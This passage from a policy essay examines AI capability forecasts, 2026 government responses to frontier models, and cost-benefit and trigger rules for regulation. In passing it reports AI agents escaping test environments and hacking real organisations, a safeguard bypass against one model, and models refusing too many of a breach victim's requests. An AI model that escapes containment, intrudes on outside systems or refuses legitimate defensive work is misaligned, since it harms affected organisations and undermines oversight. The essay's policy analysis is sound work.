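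Even if the whole 33-fold gap is real, it is only about five doublings. If the time horizon on real work doubled every 131 days, it would reach the benchmark's current level in less than two years. Naam's more important finding is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the benchmark will become a steadily worse guide to real work. This finding covers only four months at one company, but some of the evidence for acceleration comes from periods no longer than that.

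This objection is weaker for forecasts of hacking, because a hacker knows whether a break-in has worked, which makes hacking easy to train and measure. The doubts about judgement apply more to automated research, and so to any forecast that depends on recursive self-improvement.

### Money, chips and the economy

AI progress also depends on inputs that can't double every few months forever. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the computing power used for training and the number of people working on AI to grow more slowly in the coming years. Leaving aside any help from AI itself, they thought this would slow progress. METR saw no sign of such a limit at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it found.

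Companies need revenue to keep buying chips, and so far they have it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

The wider economy shows much less. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Most of this comes from spending on AI rather than from its use, and he called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of the companies it surveyed said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the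 same share as before.

A sceptic can reasonably ask why productivity figures show so little effect from AI that is supposedly about to surpass every expert. One answer is that adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Another is that a survey in August mostly reflects models from months earlier. Even experts who expect very capable AI expect a long delay before it automates all labour. The survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave a median date of 2116 for full automation. Todd's figures suggest that customers value what they are buying, although some may be paying for experiments they will later abandon.

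The economic figures are good evidence against imminent mass unemployment, since a company that replaced its staff with AI would eventually show the change in its accounts. They are weak evidence about hacking, because McKinsey's surveys don't cover criminals and an attack can succeed without any change in national productivity. They are also weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, which could happen inside a few companies while the rest of the economy is still adopting older models.

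### Months, a few years or longer

The curves are most reliable for forecasts of several months and fairly reliable for forecasts of about a year. Six months after April 2026, the horizons projected from the slowest and fastest rates in the table differ by a factor of 2.3, which is no larger than the possible error in METR's measurements. The gap grows to a factor of five after a year and 27 after two years.

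The data support predicting that models will handle longer tasks over two or three years, but not when they will reach a given length. Even at the slowest rate, models would reach month-long software tasks by early 2028, so a government would be unwise to plan on models staying as they are. But the data don't show whether it should expect models that do a month's work or several years' work. Projections beyond two or three years begin to lose their meaning. Doubling every 131 days until April 2030 would produce a horizon of about 19 working years, and nobody has timed a person on a task of that length.

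A forecast can also go beyond its evidence even when its date is close. METR has tracked performance on software tasks, including hacking, across models released over seven years. A prediction that models in mid-2027 will handle hacking tasks that take a skilled person a week assumes that this trend will continue a little longer. A prediction that AI will outdo the best human researchers by the same date depends on judgement, where models still do badly in METR's tests, and on an acceleration that METR has measured at one company.

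## What governments did in 2026 and on what evidence

In 2026, governments had to decide what to do about AI without knowing which of these forecasts was right. They reacted more to what models could already do than to predictions, but the strongest evidence did not always lead to the strongest action. The US government took two models off the market because of one report about a model's safeguards, yet it settled for a voluntary agreement after the Hugging Face break-in.

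| Date | What happened | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The White House proposed a light-touch framework | Concern that regulation would hold AI back |
| Spring | Officials delayed wider access to Mythos Preview | Warnings from companies that had tried it, and a shortage of computing power |
| 2 June | President Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models | The hacking ability of recent models |
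| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 26 June | OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials | Fear of similar hacking risks |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord | Months of escapes and break-ins |
| 18 November | California officials recommended a shutdown power | The same incidents, and fear of self-improving AI |

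### From a light touch to a voluntary review

In March the White House still wanted as little AI regulation as possible. In its framework, it asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a few weeks later. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine critical infrastructure, and that officials began to talk about controls. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drugmakers must. The White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies.

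Jim Banks, a Republican senator, thought Mythos was only one example of a much broader challenge. In a letter to officials (*Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked what they would do if a company refused, for financial or political reasons, to share information or give them access to a model. He also took seriously the prospect of AI that outperforms people at AI research, but he concluded that America had to build it before China did. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same prospect and wants companies to pause work on better algorithms.

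Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its opening section still refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks and decide which models the review covered. A developer could give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

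The review fit the evidence fairly well. Mythos had shown that a model could find dangerous flaws in software, and a few weeks' notice lets programmers fix some of them. The review would be less useful against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to prepare. Companies could also refuse to take part. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

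### The June restrictions

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners. The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

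The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two provisions, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines:

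- A regulation on military-intelligence uses (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) covers users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
- A section of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

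Even if the models qualify as controlled technology, letting someone use them may not be an export. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

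The department's best reply would be that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. The essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not count sharing that version as a release.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's legal position, though he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought the law's definition of "technology" might cover dangerous information that a model produces. But he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

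### What the government knew

The letter gave no details of the danger. Rozenshtein summarises the government's case as presented by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In that account, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the bypass as allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon".

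Anthropic at first said that the technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers and added that Fable 5 had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried on the same task could produce the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

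If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced what attackers could do. The company had an interest in this result, but other researchers could check it by giving the same task to the models that were still available. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

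Officials still had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so a bypass that unlocked those abilities would have been much more serious than the small weakness in the safeguards that the Amazon report showed. The order made sense only as a precaution against a larger weakness that nobody had found.

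### What changed before the government relented

To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, rather than making the underlying model less capable. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards were grounds for a worldwide withdrawal.

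Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most important new models, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work the company was already doing. But Anthropic agreed to much of what the executive order had called voluntary while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market.

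On 26 June, the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" (in a non-technical sense) with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

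Much less is known about the restrictions on OpenAI. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say the government barred the model's public release, while Leicht wrote elsewhere that officials told the company "to hold off for a while". No public order set out the legal authority or the evidence. Officials lifted these restrictions at the end of June too.

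### The senators' letter

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration, objecting to restrictions that officials had imposed case by case, without public standards, and asking for an explanation. The senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, and cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason not to be passive (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

They worried that customers would switch to Chinese models if the government could cut off American ones without notice. They pointed out that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence because a share price can rise for many reasons. Their better example is that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused too many of its requests, so restrictions meant to stop attackers also hindered a victim.

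The senators asked which laws the administration would rely on, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable risk. They also asked about informal demands that companies change their models under threat of export controls. They wanted an answer within 30 days.

The executive order had required agencies to design the voluntary review by 1 August, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Leicht reported that the administration then refused to publish the framework. Companies and their customers had to guess what would lead the government to intervene again.

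### A voluntary accord after the break-ins

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

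The evidence was much stronger than in June because agents had now broken into real organisations. But export controls, the method used in June, would have done little to prevent the July break-in, because they restrict who can use a model and these agents attacked during OpenAI's own tests. Leicht and Phillips-Robins had warned in July that controls on releases would miss dangers from models that companies use internally.

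The accord covers companies' internal controls but relies on the companies to respond to warnings. On the day they signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside auditors could help if they can publish their findings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

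### The November proposals

The recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November went further. They would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

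They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Like Amodei's proposed speed limits, this cap depends mainly on a projection, as few other government proposals of 2026 do. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

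*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is an unsigned policy paper that names no sponsor. It proposes a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the categories that American agencies use for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and federal agencies would publish its levels within six months. More dangerous models would need stronger safeguards, which federal examiners working inside the companies would check. Defence contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

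The paper includes no emergency power. It calls for examiners to find problems early because "by the time an incident occurs", it is too late to prevent the harm. The comparison with nuclear facilities is only partly helpful because officials can classify a nuclear site by how much radioactive material it holds, but would have to classify an AI model from tests that may soon be out of date.

Members of Congress have also become more ambitious. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

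| Proposal | Power to stop a model | What would set it off |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Immediate shutdown, plus a cap on recursive self-improvement | An emergency for the shutdown, and a risk of catastrophic harm for the cap |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No emergency power | Nothing, though a higher hazard level would require stronger safeguards |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Emergency order to stop a model | A "serious and immediate danger" |
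| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Refusal to approve a release | No emergency needed, since every advanced model would require approval |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Temporary suspension or restriction | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |

Bureau of AI reported that the revised FRONTIER Act would also add penalties for near misses and require companies to report more kinds of incident, including deception by models. These changes would help officials collect evidence before anyone is hurt. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the United States has moved since March from opposing new AI regulation to something close to licensing, without Congress passing a law.

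### Britain's emphasis on defence

A UK minister called instead to "harden and build defenses". One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a catastrophe is imminent. Better-protected networks also help against open-weight models, which no government can recall. But they would do little to stop someone using AI to make a biological weapon.

Some British politicians also want the government to have stronger powers. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of a "power to stop" and of any statutory power to obtain access to models. AISI's hacking tests are some of the best evidence any government has, but without a statutory power of access, a developer can refuse to let AISI test its next model.

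### Other laws a president could use

Two older laws often come up when people ask what else a president could do in an emergency.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The US Treasury already uses it to stop companies providing some cloud services to Russia, so it may cover remote access more clearly than export law does. But the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as an even weaker basis for the June order. The act protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology was designed for imports, so it would not fit well either. A new emergency declaration could fix that, but it would not remove the act's protection for informational materials.

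The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first and to provide information about their industry. It is therefore a better basis for demanding information or work from an AI company than for stopping a release. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

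Neither law gives officials a clear power to stop an American company from offering a dangerous model to Americans. Even the June order formally applied only to foreign nationals. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. A company that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans, including any who were criminals.

### Did officials misuse their powers?

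The June restrictions give some support to the fear that governments will use emergency powers against companies they dislike. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, saying it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic "out of our building".

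The order looks more like haste and poor judgement than a plan to destroy Anthropic. The report that prompted it came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks after the order, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. The order still shows how much damage officials can do without clear standards, even if they act in good faith.

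The Pentagon's decision in February to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk is more troubling. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The dispute was over what the government could do with the model, not over a dangerous ability discovered in it.

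*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes conflicting court rulings on whether the US government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

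The California ruling is the best evidence that officials have already misused a security power against an AI company. The appeals court's decision is a reason for caution about that conclusion, but its reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since every developer can influence its own models.

Informal pressure may be harder to control than either formal power. Leicht thinks the June order taught companies that they cannot safely release a frontier model without involving the government first. Companies don't always comply, though. In early December, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new weaknesses in cryptography, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research in that field. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced new safeguards and restricted access to the findings,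 but it did not announce a pause. Anthropic could challenge the supply-chain designations in court because they were formal decisions. When a company quietly agrees to delay a model, there may be no order for a judge to review, and the public may never learn what evidence the government had.

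## How much evidence is enough, and what would change the assessment

Even if officials had published their evidence in June, people would still have needed a way to judge whether it was enough. A simple rule is to act when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is its size, *r* is the share of it that acting would avert, and *C* is the cost of acting. This is Learned Hand's formula with *r* added, because a measure that doesn't work isn't worth taking, no matter how grave the danger is.

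### A worked example

Suppose a wave of AI-run cyberattacks would do $500 billion of damage, and a temporary halt to new AI releases would prevent half of it and cost $50 billion. If *p* is the probability of the attacks without a halt, the halt is worthwhile when *p* × $250 billion is more than $50 billion, which means when *p* is above 20%. Someone who puts the probability at 25% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support the halt, although they may think they disagree about it.

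The threshold depends heavily on *L*. The $500 billion figure is roughly what cybercrime already costs the world each year, according to an estimate cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026), but *L* could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the attacks would do $100 billion of damage, the halt makes sense only if they are certain to happen, whereas at $1 trillion a 10% probability is enough.

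Different measures also need different amounts of evidence. The costs and effects in this table are invented, and *L* is again $500 billion:

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm averted | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $0.2 billion | 2% | 2% |
| Compulsory testing before release | $5 billion | 20% | 5% |
| Temporary halt to releases | $50 billion | 50% | 20% |
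| Long halt to all frontier development | $400 billion | 80% | 100% |

If a government already requires testing, it should judge the temporary halt only by what the halt adds. Replacing testing with a halt would avert another 30% of the harm for another $45 billion, which raises the threshold for a halt from 20% to 30%. The case for a halt is therefore weaker when a cheaper measure already averts some of the harm.

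Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the expected harm from cyberattacks directly. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, and subtracted the same product for a world without AI. By their estimate, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of damage a year if it were open to the public. About $50 billion of this would come from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also have good AI tools. Even if those tools cancelled out the full $50 billion, about $18 billion would remain.

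Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, as they acknowledge, so the result is more useful for demonstrating the method than for measuring the danger. It would also be hard to check, because an extra $68 billion would raise global cybercrime damage by only about 14%, while plausible estimates of that damage vary by a factor of ten. The FBI's count of reported losses, $16.6 billion in 2024, covers only a small part of the total, but a sudden jump in it would be easier to notice.

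### The value of waiting

A government can also wait for better evidence, an option the rule so far leaves out. Economists have long treated the ability to wait as valuable in itself. As *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains, a company should usually demand more than a small expected profit before making an investment it can't reverse, because investing now gives up the chance to learn more first.

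To include this in the rule, let *r′* be the share of the harm that the government could still avert if it waited for a clear warning. Acting now has an expected net benefit of *prL* − *C*. Waiting has an expected net benefit of *p*(*r′L* − *C*), because the government pays only if the danger turns out to be real. Acting now is better if

*p* > *C* / ((*r* − *r′*)*L* + *C*)

For the temporary halt, this gives:

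| Share of harm the government can still avert after a warning | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 50% (waiting loses nothing) | 100% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% or less | 20% |

If a late response would work almost as well as an early one, the government should wait, even when the danger is probably small and the halt would pass the simple rule. If a late response would achieve little, waiting has no value and the threshold returns to 20%.

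Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough for the response to take effect. After Mythos Preview appeared, defenders had about six months before open-weight models were likely to catch up. That was long enough to fix a known flaw in a program, but not to replace a hospital's old computers or pass most laws. A government can therefore reasonably wait to order a shutdown, which takes effect quickly, while starting at once on defences that take years. The exception is a model whose developer is about to release the weights, because no later order could recall them.

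The calculation also assumes that there will be a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's hardest network, but a few months later GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run. If there is only an even chance of a useful warning, the 50% threshold in the second row falls to 29%.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds the same trade-off in climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early becomes more valuable if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. For AI, the better choice may depend on the risk. Researchers can learn about hacking in weeks by running more tests, but a good trial in a biology laboratory takes months.

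People also learn about a technology by using it, and a halt would interrupt that. OpenAI learned how badly its containment worked when its agents escaped. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning mathematically. In the model, a company knows more than its regulator about a technology but doesn't bear all the harm, and nobody can reverse the technology's growth. The best policy is then for the regulator to cap how far the company may expand the technology at each date, and to adjust the cap as evidence comes in. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does so to keep the option of stopping if it gets bad news, and society benefits from that caution too.

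They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This somewhat supports Amodei's speed limits. But the proof assumes a regulator that acts in society's interest and can measure and enforce the cap, and the model has only one company and no foreign rivals. Opponents of a speed limit would challenge these assumptions.

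Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, similarly found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, whereas companies usually adopt a faster-improving product more quickly.

### When the harm is extinction

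If *L* is unlimited, the rule justifies any measure with even a tiny chance of preventing the harm. It would justify both a worldwide halt to AI and a race to build a protective AI before someone builds a dangerous one, so it is no help in choosing between them.

Economists avoid this problem by using the value people place on their own survival. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even without counting future generations. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during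 Covid-19 in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much higher figure. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even on estimates as low as those of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers extinction very unlikely. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which no proposed measure could do.

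The threshold for action depends heavily on *r*. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $50 billion measure that halved the risk of extinction would be worthwhile if the risk were above about one in 34,000. If the same measure averted only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be about 1.5%. Hubinger's 10% is above both thresholds, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject the measure either way. For the many people whose estimates fall between the two, knowing how well the measure would work matters more than a better estimate of *p*.

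This gives sceptics a stronger argument than saying extinction is impossible. They can argue that an American halt would move the work to less careful developers abroad, in which case *r* could be negative. Supporters of a halt have to explain why that wouldn't happen, for example because other governments would join and inspectors could check their compliance.

### When nobody knows the probability

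Nobody can measure *p* for an event that has never happened. People who want to act early reply that severity should count for more. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a "blind spot" in multiplying probability by severity, where an extreme but improbable harm can be rated a minimal risk. Assessing severity first would avoid this.

Their opponents worry about the opposite mistake. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers the case where a regulator greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe, and so delays or bans a useful technology. A severity-first rule makes this mistake more likely, because it gives the regulator less reason to question a small or invented probability.

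Sarma and colleagues weigh both mistakes. They point out that the harm from bad regulation is easy to underestimate, since nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. They therefore favour measures that would be useful in most futures, such as expert staff and the ability to test models. A government can adopt these without settling on *p*, but that leaves open when it should do something more drastic.

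### Triggers

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a trigger, which specifies what they would do if particular evidence appeared. AI companies use triggers in what *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier safety policies. A company names a dangerous capability in advance and promises to add certain safeguards if a model has it.

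Sarma and colleagues argue that different policies require different evidence. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, provided the government has prepared the programmes beforehand. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. But security measures should be based on demonstrated capability, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no customer can use it yet. Evaluators therefore need to test models before release.

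They add that officials should check whether the new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. The June order against Fable 5 would have failed this check if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same.

A rule based on capability is a reasonable compromise between the two sides. It allows regulation before anyone has died, without relying on a forecast of what models will do in two years. It also commits people who fear AI to accepting less regulation if the capabilities don't appear.

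Sarma and colleagues suggest two findings that should make governments reconsider their plans: that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and that it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The closest published figures are Mythos Preview's time horizon of about 17 hours and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. Neither finding has been made yet, but on recent trends both could be made in 2027.

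They don't want these findings to trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and become too capable for many tests to measure, without much change in policy, because people disagreed about what each result meant. This caution makes sense for a shutdown, which could do great damage if the test was misleading, but less sense for measures that would do little harm. If a finding leads only to another discussion, a company or government can still choose to do nothing. A better design would make some responses automatic, such as notifying the government and running more tests, and leave a shutdown to human judgement.

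### Writing a trigger that works

Anterola and colleagues wanted a trigger that would apply to every company. For hacking, they chose AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones. A model would need stronger safeguards if it ever completed the whole attack using a fixed amount of computing power. The amount is fixed because models do better with more computing power, so a company could otherwise avoid the trigger by testing with less.

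They compare two cases from April 2026 to show why a shared trigger would help:

| Model | Complete attacks | Formal response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | OpenAI applied its "High" cyber threshold, added safeguards and limited some access |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold |

But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without having a trigger, so it was at least as cautious as the company that had one. The benefit of a trigger is that outsiders know what to expect from the next company.

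The proposed rule can also be triggered by a single lucky success, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts, as they recommend, and a higher threshold would protect better against flukes.

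For AI research, their proposed trigger is AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They derived it from the companies' existing policies, so the companies should find it easy to accept. But it would come very late, after at least 15 months of normal progress had happened in three. METR's estimate that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year earlier is well below that threshold.

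They could not write a usable trigger for the risk of biological weapons. An attacker would have to complete several stages, from planning and obtaining a pathogen to releasing it, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the chance is 50% for planning and 10% for each of three later stages. The attacker then succeeds one time in 2,000. If AI makes planning certain to succeed, the overall chance rises only to one in 1,000. AI would add much more danger if it also helped with the later stages, or gave the attacker several ways to get past one of them.

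Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well. Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process. On written laboratory plans, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the company's warning level of two. Experts judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

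### Why critics distrust triggers

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such red lines would work. One former researcher at a leading company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters thought red lines would be hard to define, because a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure, while a precise one, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger.

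Barnett supports strong restrictions but sees the same difficulty, because benchmarks often miss important abilities and nobody has a reliable way to turn a score into a level of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that most company thresholds are still qualitative. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore recommends combining capability tests with evidence about attackers and the damage they could do.

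Governments have written few triggers of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI and only 24 on capabilities, of which about a fifth are binding. Bans on uses are easier to write but do little about a model that acts without permission.

Companies can also abandon triggers they set for themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, eight had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, because it saw little use in stopping alone. These cases are a good argument for putting triggers in law, although legislatures may struggle to update thresholds as quickly as models improve.

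*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) raises two further objections. First, people can block action by disputing where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, as countries have done in climate negotiations. The phrase "serious and immediate danger" in one of the November proposals invites that dispute. Second, crises rarely arrive as planners expect. The British government put influenza at the top of its list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but in planning for it, the government did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

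### Preparing without knowing what will happen

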